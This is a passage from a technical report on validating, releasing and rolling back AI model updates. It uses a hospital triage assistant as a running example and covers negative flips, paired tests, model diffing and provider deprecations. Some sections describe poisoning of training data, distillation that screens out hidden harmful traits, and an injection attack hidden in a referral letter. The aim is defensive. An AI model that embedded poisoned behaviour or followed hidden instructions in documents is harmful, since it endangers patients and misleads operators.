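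Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoided some of these problems by dividing only the data used for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. They made 500 copies of a language model with about a billion parameters and trained each on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request. The copies' combined vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to force a different valid tool call. Running all 500 copies in turn on one processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them at the same time would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

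Ghitu and Wicker also divided human preference data among 20 copies of three small models. With the basic method, one altered example provably could not change the first token of the answer for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine altered examples, this fell to between 10% and 46%. Against one altered example, the guarantee extended only about six tokens into an answer on average. In practice, the copies' vote resisted much larger attacks. When a tenth of the preference data was altered, the attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model but in less than 6% against the vote.

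All the copies in each vote came from one pretrained model. As with the shared image features, the guarantee does not cover anything that model had already learned, so web documents that corrupted it could affect every vote.

### Keeping only what several sources teach

Running hundreds of models for every patient would be expensive. Narang and colleagues instead use several models during training and deploy only one. They train a separate teacher model on each source of data, combine the teachers' predictions into new training answers, and train a fresh copy of the base model on those answers.

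One of their rules compares each teacher with the base model at every token. If all the teachers have raised a token's probability, the rule uses the smallest increase, and if all have lowered it, the smallest decrease. If they disagree on the direction, it restores the base model's probability. It then rescales the results so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model gives the word "strain" a probability of 0.20, and three teachers give it 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. The rule uses 0.30 before rescaling. If the third teacher had stayed at 0.20, the rule would use 0.20, however much the other two had raised it.

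The researchers tested this with bad medical advice. All four teachers learned to recognise what a user's request was about, and one to three of them also learned from harmful medical answers. The final model recognised requests correctly 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the base model. It gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of 80 answers, even when three of the four teachers had learned from the harmful answers and an ordinary majority vote could have gone the wrong way. When the researchers required the support of only three teachers instead of all four, 45% of 80 answers were bad.

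The rule does not remove a harmful habit that every teacher passes on, and one supplier could pose as several. When the teachers disagree, the rule falls back on the base model, so it also keeps any inherited defect that only some teachers would have corrected. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds that each teacher still learns the hidden trait in its own data, although the combined model does not express it.

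Requiring every source to agree can also remove useful knowledge. Narang and colleagues taught three of four teachers to end with a joke. A rule that required support from all four teachers produced no jokes in 128 answers, while one that required support from three produced 104. If only one of the hospital's data suppliers had good accounts of dissection, either rule could discard what the teacher trained on those accounts had learned.

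## Checking a new version against the old one

Assistants with separate data and separate suppliers are expensive, but the hospital already runs a version that lacks any defect the next update introduces. If engineers give the current and updated versions the same patients' notes, a new defect shows up as a difference between the answers, which they can find without knowing which answer is right.

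In 500 of the hospital's 10,000 test cases, exactly one of the two versions was right. A doctor who reviewed only the cases where the answers differed would read those 500, plus any that the two versions got wrong in different ways. She would find all 14 dissections that the update made the assistant miss, but she would have to pick them out from among 400 improvements.

She would not find the two dissections that both versions label "can wait", because comparing the versions cannot reveal a defect that the new one inherited from the old. A regression can also become an inherited defect. If the hospital releases the faulty update and compares the next version only with that update, both may miss the same 14 patients. To prevent this, engineers can keep an older version as a second reference and add every regression they find to a permanent set of tests.

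### Counting negative flips

Researchers call a regression on a single input a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% as follows:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
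| Old version right | 87% | 3% |
| Old version wrong | 5% | 5% |

The negative flip rate is 3%, and the update corrected 5% of cases, so the net gain is two points. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by only the cases that the old version got right, which would make the rate 3/90, or 3.3%.

An accurate new version has less room for negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions made errors independently. Here the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.08, or 7.2%, so the relative rate is 42%. The hospital's update is dangerous but has a relative rate of only 16%, because missed dissections are weighted the same as other mistakes.

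Negative flips can occur without any deliberate change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of images, yet they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one model with the other would introduce errors on about one image in twenty.

Language models show the same pattern. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the results with human assessors' grades. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the assessors more often than version 3.1 did, but still had a regression rate of 5.7%. The effect of changing models also depended on the prompt. On one set of queries,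 moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement from 56% to 36% with one prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% with another. A hospital that has tuned its prompt for one model therefore has to test that prompt again with the next.

Some apparent flips on multiple-choice tests are lucky guesses that did not recur. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of these. If a question has *k* options and a model that does not know the answer guesses evenly among them, the expected share of such flips is

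(1 − old accuracy) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − new accuracy).

With four options, this accounts for about 0.3 of the 3 percentage points in the example.

### Training a new version to keep the old right answers

Developers can try to prevent negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalize the new model when its output differs from the old model's, with a larger penalty on examples the old model got right. This leaves the new model freer to correct the old one's mistakes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method lowered the negative flip rate between two models of the same design from 6.4% to 2.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

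Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, adapted the idea to language models that companies fine-tune for a task. When a new base model arrives, they train a small addition to it, called a compatibility adapter:

1. They first fine-tune the new base model for the task in the usual way and copy the result as a starting point.
2. They give the copy text from the task's training data and check whether it predicts each next token correctly.
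3. Where the prediction is right, they train the copy to match the new model's probabilities. Where it is wrong, they train it to match the old model's.

In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter reduced negative flips on a test of everyday language understanding from 10.3% to 6.1% of questions. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 80%, which by itself reduces flips. The relative rate fell from 52% to 41%, so only about half of the reduction came from greater agreement with the old model's right answers. The adapter helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate. In one update with a larger gain in accuracy, from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on the same test rose from 3.1% to 3.3%.

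The later method with the clearest effect on flips is again for images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses updates that add new categories, which tend to make the model assign examples from the old categories to the new ones. The method makes the model keep a wider margin around the old categories, and it cut negative flips on ImageNet from 9.2% to 6.0%. A hospital that added a sixth level to its five-level urgency scale would face a similar problem.

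Recent work on language models is mostly about preventing them from forgetting old skills, and the results conflict. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models largely kept their scores on other tasks when they learned from their own answers, with a better-informed copy of the model as teacher. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method caused more forgetting than a standard form of reinforcement learning when models were trained on one task after another, and that it could make training collapse. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) describes adding extra prompts on which the model being trained had to match the base model. This improved five of eight scores outside the training task and lowered accuracy on the task itself by only 0.18 points.

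These three studies compare average scores, which can stay level while many individual answers change. Harmon and colleagues counted the individual answers that changed in almost 30 combinations of model and training. They found low to moderate forgetting in most combinations and no reliable benefit from merging the weights of the old and new models. Training can reduce the number of regressions, but developers still have to look for the rest before release.

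### From offline tests to full release

A careful developer releases an update to users gradually. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a five-step proposal: a replay of past tasks, a sandbox run, a canary release, independent review and wider release, with criteria for rolling back. The table gives a common sequence for a service with many users.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
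|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Engineers run both versions on stored cases | Regressions on anything in the test set | Inputs that nobody included |
| Shadow running | The new version answers copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers | Crashes, delays and changed answers on real inputs | How users react, and what happens after a wrong answer |
| Canary release | A small share of users gets the new version | Faults that appear only in real use, if they are frequent or obvious | Rare defects, and wrong answers that look right |
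| A/B test | Engineers assign users to the old or new version at random and compare outcomes | Effects on whatever they measure | Harm that they do not measure or that appears later |
| Full release | Everyone gets the new version | Rarer defects, once somebody notices them | Defects that nobody reports |

Offline tests work best when the test cases stay fixed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. For AI agents, *AgentDevel* (2026) bases each release decision on separate counts of the examples that newly fail and those that newly pass. The tests should also cover the software around the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the new failures, or negative flips, that occur when engineers replace a retriever, the component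 that finds documents for a model to read.

Shadow running tests the new version on live inputs, including those nobody thought to store. If the hospital ran the new assistant this way, it could see every patient whose urgency level the update would have changed, while nurses kept using the old version. The method works less well for conversations, because each user's next message responds to the old version's answer. It is also awkward for assistants that take actions, such as ordering blood tests, because engineers have to block or simulate the new version's actions.

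Shadow running shows where two versions differ but not which one is right. Sheng and Lu tested whether engineers could detect regressions automatically from signals such as the new model's confidence. On a large multiple-choice test, low confidence ranked a regression above an unharmed answer 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers already knew the old model had been right. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other signals did better on some programming and mathematics problems, but none worked best for every task and update, so people still have to review many of the differences.

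A canary release limits how many people a fault can harm, but also how much evidence the test produces. If 5% of the hospital's 1,000 daily arrivals go to the new assistant, it will handle one patient with a dissection every ten days on average. An A/B test gives more evidence about outcomes, but only those the hospital chooses to measure. If it measures waiting times and patient satisfaction, an assistant that tells people with dissections to relax may score well. Both kinds of test failed to catch faulty updates at AI companies in 2025.

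*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a staged upgrade process on software agents that control robots. The first screening rejected 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones. When the process also included sandbox tests, shadow running, monitoring and rollback, no unsafe upgrade became active. The results show that the stages can complement one another, but not how many unforeseen defects they would stop, because the researchers chose the faults themselves.

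### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an update lowers accuracy from 90% to 89%, and the hospital wants an A/B test to detect this. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (80% power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

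7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. The formula gives about 14,750 patients per group. The hospital would need a month if it put half of its 1,000 daily arrivals in each group. A canary release to 5% of patients would take more than five months to detect the same fall.

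The numbers are this high partly because the two groups contain different patients, and one may have more difficult cases by chance. In a paired comparison, both versions assess the same patients, so this source of variation disappears. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares Yiddish language models, gives this as the reason why a paired test detects differences more easily. If *d* is the share of cases on which exactly one version is right, the number of patients needed is approximately

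7.85 × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If *d* is 5%, made up of 3% negative flips and 2% corrections, the paired comparison needs about 3,900 cases, which shadow running could collect in four days. It also takes much less checking. An A/B test needs a reliable judgement on each of its 29,500 patients, while the paired comparison needs one only where the versions' answers differ. That is about 200 patients, plus any whom both versions got wrong in different ways.

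The advantage of the paired comparison depends on the two versions making many of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, exactly one version would be right on 18.8% of cases, and the paired comparison would need about 14,750 patients too. Shared mistakes make the difference between the old and new versions easier to measure, although they also make a vote between them less useful.

Engineers usually analyse paired results with McNemar's test, which ignores every case on which both versions are right or both are wrong. If an update made no difference overall, the remaining cases would split between corrections and regressions like tosses of a fair coin. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, in which a new method corrects eight and breaks one. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only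 3.9% of the time, so the improvement is just significant at the 5% level.

In the hospital's test, the update produced 400 corrections and 100 regressions, which is very strong evidence that it improved the assistant on average. Among the dissection cases, it produced no corrections and 14 regressions. Fourteen flips of a fair coin would all land the same way about once in 8,000 attempts, so the test is also very strong evidence that the update made the assistant worse at recognising dissections.

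### Rare inputs and random answers

The 14 missed dissections lower average accuracy from 90% to 89.86%. Detecting that drop by testing each version on a separate group of patients would take about 725,000 patients per group, or four years of arrivals. Testing both versions on the same patients would take fewer, but the hospital would still need about 206,000 if the update also changed the results in 5% of other cases, as often for the better as for the worse.

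If the engineers look at dissections alone, they need very few cases. Six regressions and no corrections are enough for significance at the 5% level. This update breaks 70% of dissection cases, so a test on ten archived cases will detect the problem about 85% of the time. The hospital should therefore report results separately for each dangerous condition. But if it checks a hundred conditions at the 5% level, it should expect up to five false alarms from a harmless update, so the engineers have to repeat the test on new cases before blaming the update.

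Random sampling of words also adds noise to the comparison. Suppose the assistant gives the right answer four times out of five in 10% of cases, and its answers in all other cases never vary. If the hospital runs the same version twice, 1.6% of cases will appear to be negative flips and another 1.6% will appear to be corrections. Engineers can measure this noise by comparing the old version with itself before they compare it with the new one.

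Asking each question several times makes real changes easier to detect. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked models 2,000 exam questions ten times each and looked for changes larger than random variation would explain. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the new version did worse on 10.3% of the questions and better on 11.0%. It did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. Some of these changes may still be noise, because ten answers give only a rough estimate for a question that a model gets right half the time. But for about 70% of the questions that Cacioli counted as changed, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least four.

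Cacioli also compared the two versions in the usual way, with one answer per question and the random choice of words switched off. This missed 42% of the changes he had found by asking each question repeatedly. In those cases the chance of a right answer had risen or fallen, but not by enough to change whether the single answer was right. Of the 329 changes this method did report, 83 were too small to distinguish from noise when Cacioli asked repeatedly. He estimates that three answers per question would be enough for most purposes.

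Turning off random sampling does not always make a model's answers repeatable, because a commercial service may process the same request differently each time. Yu and colleagues checked this by running their Gemini tests three times, and agreement with the human assessors varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. The average is therefore reliable, but individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

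### Comparing what happens inside the models

All these comparisons depend on somebody supplying an input that triggers the defect. Researchers use model diffing to look for changes that no test covers. They compare the two models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each model produces internally as it reads a text. To do this, they train a simpler network, called a crosscoder, to rebuild both models' activations from a shared set of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a medical emergency or a flattering tone. A feature that helps to rebuild only the new model's activations may represent something that the update added.

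*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures. The researchers compared a Llama model with a Qwen model and reserved 5% of the features for things found in only one of them. To check that the shared features meant the same thing in both, they took an internal direction that makes one model flatter its users and translated it into the other model. The second model then flattered users in a similar way.

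The method is less reliable for small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that earlier crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle shifts caused by fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and proposes a version designed for them. A change in how an assistant interprets tearing back pain could easily be that subtle. Engineers would also have to interpret the features and then confirm with ordinary tests that a suspicious one causes wrong answers. Because the method looks for differences, it misses defects inherited from the old version, just as a comparison of outputs does. It requires access to both versions' weights, so the hospital could not use it on a vendor's closed model.

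### Detecting changes that a provider does not announce

The hospital can compare versions only if it knows there is a new one. Companies that rent access to models can change the weights, the system prompt or the serving stack without telling their customers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting these changes as a statistical testing problem. A customer records the model's behaviour at the start, sends requests again later, and calculates whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. The test has to be cheap as well as accurate, because the customer pays for every request.

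*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reduces the cost by asking for a single token and recording the probabilities the model assigned to each possible choice. These probabilities shift even when a change is too small to alter the visible answer. The researchers estimate the cost at 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. They checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

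The researchers could not confirm what had changed. They asked some of the providers, and two replied that they could not share details. One of the two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Some changes may have been harmless, such as a move to different hardware. The method also works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. If the provider doesn't, customers can compare samples of ordinary text, as *You've Changed* (2025) does. Comparing text can also detect some changes to the prompt, including hidden instructions that an attacker has inserted.

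A detected change is a reason for the hospital to rerun the frozen tests that day, because the change alone does not show whether its assistant has become worse at recognising dissections. The hospital needs the old version's stored answers to compare against, since it may no longer be able to run the old version.

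## How rollback works and what it cannot undo

If the frozen tests show that an update has made the triage assistant worse at recognising dissections, returning to the previous version is usually the quickest fix. Whether the hospital can do that in minutes depends mostly on what it saved before the update.

### The procedure

Engineers prepare for a rollback by saving the whole working configuration under a single release number. This includes the weights, the system prompt, the surrounding software, the settings, the input and output filters, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number.

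Restoring only some of a system's parts can make it malfunction. Weights are trained with a particular tokenizer, so if engineers combine old weights with a new tokenizer, the number for "tearing" may correspond to a different word in the old weights. Other mismatches are harder to notice. If each of the six parts has an old and a new version, there are 64 possible combinations, and the hospital has tested only two. An engineer who hurriedly restores the old weights but forgets the old prompt releases a third combination that hasn't been tested.

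The hospital should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. A good trigger reacts quickly to a real fault and seldom to anything else. Suppose the rule is to roll back after three missed dissections in a row. If a version misses each dissection with probability *m*, independently of the others, the average number of dissections before the rule takes effect is

(1 − *m*³) / ((1 − *m*)*m*³).

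In the hospital's test the faulty version missed 80% of dissections, so it would trigger the alarm after about five cases, or two and a half days. The old version missed 10%, so it would cause a false alarm only about once every 1,100 cases, or every year and a half. These estimates hold only if the hospital learns of each missed dissection at once. Some patients die at home or go to another hospital, so somebody has to follow them up.

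To roll back an update, engineers stop the roll-out, start the saved version, try it on a few test cases and then direct new patients to it. If the saved version takes over a conversation already under way, it continues from text that includes the faulty version's reassurances, which may sway its answer. Repeating the assessment from the nurse's notes is safer. Engineers should also keep a copy of the faulty version, because they will need it to find the cause of the fault.

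The rollback switch has to work even if the updated system does not. A 2024 article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, discusses the failed update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. The update quickly reached machines around the world, and many could not recover until operators repaired them. An AI service can avoid this by keeping the switch on separate machines that the update does not touch.

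Finally, engineers confirm that the rollback has worked. They can rerun the 20 archived dissection cases in minutes and should again see about 18 right answers. They also need to check that every server is running the restored version, which is easy if the software records a release number with each answer. If the system then catches three dissections in a row in live cases, that is further evidence that the faulty version is gone, because the faulty version would do this less than 1% of the time.

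### How much harm happens first

The harm from a faulty update, beyond what the old version would have done, depends on how much traffic it affects and for how long:

total exposure = affected traffic × (time to notice + time to decide + time to switch).

In the hospital's case, the affected traffic is the 1.4 additional dissections the faulty update misses each day. Suppose a doctor notices the pattern after two weeks, managers take four hours to decide, and the switch takes ten minutes. The table compares ways of shortening the process. All times are illustrative except the two and a half days calculated above.

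| | Notice | Decide | Switch | Additional missed dissections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 14 days | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 19.8 |
| Faster switch | 14 days | 4 hours | 10 seconds | 19.8 |
| Immediate decision | 14 days | None | 10 minutes | 19.6 |
| Three-in-a-row trigger | 2.4 days | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 3.6 |

Noticing the fault takes so long that speeding up the other two steps hardly matters. A canary release reduces the affected traffic but also delays the trigger, which limits its benefit. With 5% of patients on the faulty version, three misses in a row would take about seven weeks. About three additional patients would go undiagnosed in that time, much as in a full release.

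In other failures, users notice the problem immediately, and the repair takes the most time. On 12 November 2026, a defect in Microsoft's network gateways, the servers that pass traffic to its online services, cut people off from their email. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a patch, restart it again and return it to the pool.

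Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) attributes the delay in fixing the outage to two problems. Microsoft had to find a defect that nobody had noticed, and the affected servers needed a restart before they could take any fix. This explains the delay better than the defect's age does. International Business Times reports that rolling back the code was not enough because the defect had been there for months, but age does not by itself prevent a rollback, and El Cronista reports that Microsoft did reverse the faulty change on part of its capacity the next morning.

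### What "validated" guarantees

Validation establishes only that one configuration gave acceptable answers to a set of tests on the day somebody ran them.

Tests have limited precision even for the conditions they cover. The old version caught 18 of 20 dissections, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is 68% to 99%. Hospital managers who take "validated" to mean "catches nine in ten" would be assuming more than the test showed.

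Passing a test is also little evidence about conditions the test left out. The change that caused Microsoft's outage had passed load tests and then run in live service for more than three months. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports that the tests used different traffic patterns and mostly older, less powerful servers. The failure came when traffic rose on newer servers while nearly 14% of capacity was already out of service. Until then, a gateway release from September would have looked safe to roll back to, although it contained the defect.

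A version's validation can also become outdated even if the version stays the same. The hospital may open a clinic whose patients describe pain in another language, or adopt new triage guidelines that were not in the old version's training data. Connected software changes too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three settings for controlling random word choice that a new version of the company's programming interface no longer accepts for any model. If the hospital rents a model from Anthropic and has moved its software to the new interface, restoring an old configuration that uses one of these settings will make its requests fail.

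Missing data is harder to notice than failed requests. If the records system has started storing blood pressure in a new field that the old software does not fetch, the restored assistant will give plausible answers without that information. The remedy is to rerun the fallback's tests whenever something connected to it changes, and to add recent cases to them. An occasional practice rollback would also show how long the switch takes.

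### Keeping the old version available

A large model needs a lot of expensive memory. For illustration, suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the hospital keeps the old version running beside the new one, it can switch back in seconds but pays for nearly twice as many chips. If it keeps the old version on disk, it pays little but has to load the weights and restart the software before anybody can use it.

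The fallback also needs enough capacity to handle all the traffic. If only half the usual servers are running the old version, each receives twice its normal load when the traffic returns. Microsoft's outage spread similarly when an automatic system moved traffic from failed servers to healthy ones, which then failed too. Engineers can lower this risk by moving traffic in steps and delaying less urgent requests.

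A hospital that rents its model depends on the provider to keep the old version running. It can pin a snapshot by requesting a particular dated release instead of a general name that the provider may later attach to a newer model. But snapshots have retirement dates. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07, sixteen months after the date in its name. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its snapshot name.

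| Provider | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |

OpenAI allows itself to act faster for safety or compliance reasons. Its list also shows three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, with no reason given for the shorter period.

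When OpenAI retires a base model, it also shuts down the versions that customers fine-tuned from it. It also set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its prompt storage service and its evaluation tools, so a hospital that kept its only copy of a prompt or test there would have had to move it. In some cases, OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

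Anthropic says the cost and complexity of offering models rise roughly in proportion to their number. It has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models available again. Preserving the weights prevents permanent loss, but it does not help a hospital that needs a retired model immediately. The hospital therefore has to choose and test another fallback before Anthropic retires the old one.

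A hospital that has downloaded a model's publicly available weights can keep using them for as long as it has suitable hardware, but the developer cannot roll back that copy if it discovers a defect. The developer can withdraw the download, publish a corrected version and warn users, but the faulty weights stay in use wherever nobody acts on the warning, including in models that others have built from them.

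### Defects older than the last update

Rolling back one version does not remove a defect that the previous version also has. Such a defect can be old. Microsoft's defect, for example, had been present for four months before it caused any trouble.

If a stored test case triggers the defect, engineers can find the release that introduced it by repeatedly halving the range they search. They test the middle release. If it has the defect, the defect entered there or earlier, and otherwise it entered later. Searching sixteen releases takes four tests, although engineers must run each test several times if the model's answers are partly random. Rolling back to the release before the defect also undoes every improvement made since, so engineers may prefer to repair the current version. If every release fails the test, the defect may come from the base model, in which case the hospital needs an assistant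 built on a different one.

### Security holes that the update had closed

Some updates fix a security hole as well as changing how the system works. Suppose the hospital's update stops an attack in which text hidden in a referral letter makes the assistant give a patient the wrong urgency level. Rolling back would let the assistant catch the 14 dissections that the update made it miss, but it would also let the attack work again.

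By the time an organisation rolls back a security patch, the attack it prevents may be better known. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that once a patch is out, attackers count on some organisations being slow to install it, and that many ransomware groups scan the internet for those organisations. An organisation that reverts the patch becomes one of those targets again.

AI has worsened this conflict by finding security flaws faster. *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, explains that attackers used to need weeks or months to turn a flaw into a working attack, which gave defenders some time to release fixes gradually. AI models can now do it in hours. When researchers found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, some operators took their sites offline until they could install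 the fix.

A series of outages in November 2026 raised the suspicion that hurried fixes were causing failures, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Business Times. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing.

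The evidence for a common cause is thin. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee that there was so far no indication that the outages were related. According to HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*, he also said on Fox News that some systems had not restarted properly after the PHP fixes, including at the National Security Agency. The agency said only that its network was offline during routine maintenance. Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause of its outage but did not say what the original gateway change was for.

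Operators need a way to undo a bad patch without reopening the security hole it fixed. They can best prepare by releasing security fixes separately from other changes, so that engineers can reverse one and keep the other. If the hospital's fix is a filter on referral letters, it can keep the filter and return everything else to the previous version, provided it has tested that combination. If the fix cannot be separated, the hospital could stop the assistant from reading outside letters, or let nurses work without the assistant until a corrected update arrives.

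Rolling back a security fix is far more dangerous when attackers are known to have used the flaw it repaired than when the flaw is obscure and hard to reach. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed.

### Stored data and completed actions

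A restored version still works with whatever the faulty one wrote. Suppose the updated assistant saved a summary for each patient and recorded "recurrent muscular back pain" for a man with an undiagnosed aortic dissection. When he returns, the restored assistant reads that summary and may again judge that he can wait. The same can happen with an assistant that keeps memories of its users. If the developer later trains a new model on the stored summaries, the regression may return months after the rollback.

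Restoring the whole database to its state before the update would remove the false summaries, but also two weeks of genuine test results and prescriptions. Recording which version wrote each entry is better, because engineers can then hide everything the faulty version wrote and regenerate it from the nurses' original notes. They also have to trace what other people and programs derived from those entries, such as a discharge letter that repeats a false summary.

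Rollback cannot undo actions already taken, but it can help the hospital find the people affected. The restored version can reassess the roughly 14,000 patients who arrived during the two weeks of the faulty update. If the two versions disagree as often as they did in the hospital's test, doctors would have about 700 or more cases to review. They could start with the patients whom the restored version rates as more urgent than the faulty version did. This should identify most of the 20 additional patients, though too late to help some of them.

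The surest protection is to delay actions that nobody can reverse. The assistant could recommend sending a patient home but leave the decision to a nurse. Microsoft's email service gained time by holding messages in a queue. El Cronista reports that during the outage Microsoft extended the period for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages.

### When old software misreads new data

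A rollback can make matters worse if the data have changed since the old version last ran. The best-documented example is the failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out what happened:

1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
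2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested afterwards whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent out orders continuously because it no longer had a working counter.
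5. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. Power Peg was still present on those servers, so flagged orders now started it there as well.

In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the delay came from working out what to do. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

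Knight could have caught and corrected the problem at almost no cost before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

The attempted rollback failed because it restored the old code on the servers while incoming orders still used the flag with its new meaning. In the old code, that flag activated Power Peg. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the losses while engineers looked for the cause. Power Peg's original validation offered no protection either, because Knight had invalidated it with a change seven years earlier.

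The same thing could happen to the hospital. Suppose an update reverses the urgency scale, so that 5 rather than 1 means "see immediately". After a rollback, the old software would read every stored 5 as least urgent. Engineers can prevent this by putting the new scale in a new field, or by marking each record with its format number so that the old software rejects records it cannot interpret. Before releasing an update, they can also run the old version on data written by the new one. If it fails, an ordinary rollback is unsafe.

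### Going back to an earlier stage of training

If bad training data caused the defect, the developer can return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on that data and resume training without it. Removing the data's influence from the finished weights is much harder, because there is no efficient way to measure what one example contributed and every later training step builds on the earlier ones.

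How much training rolling back saves depends on when the bad data came in. If a developer bought a faulty set of ratings for the last tenth of training, it only has to repeat that tenth. But developers usually shuffle web text. Souly and colleagues used 250 harmful documents in their experiments. If that many are scattered at random through a training run, the first appears on average only 0.4% of the way through, before almost any useful checkpoint.

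*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which lets developers remove data with less computation. As in Levine and Feizi's method, each model trains on its own share of the data, or shard, and the models vote. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. To remove an example, the developer restores the weights saved before that example's slice was added and retrains only that model from there.

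Suppose a shard has four slices. The model trains on the first slice, then the first two, then the first three, and finally all four. If training on one slice takes one unit of work, the total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units.

| Slice containing the bad data | Work to repeat | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 4 units | 2.5 times |
| Third | 7 units | 1.4 times |
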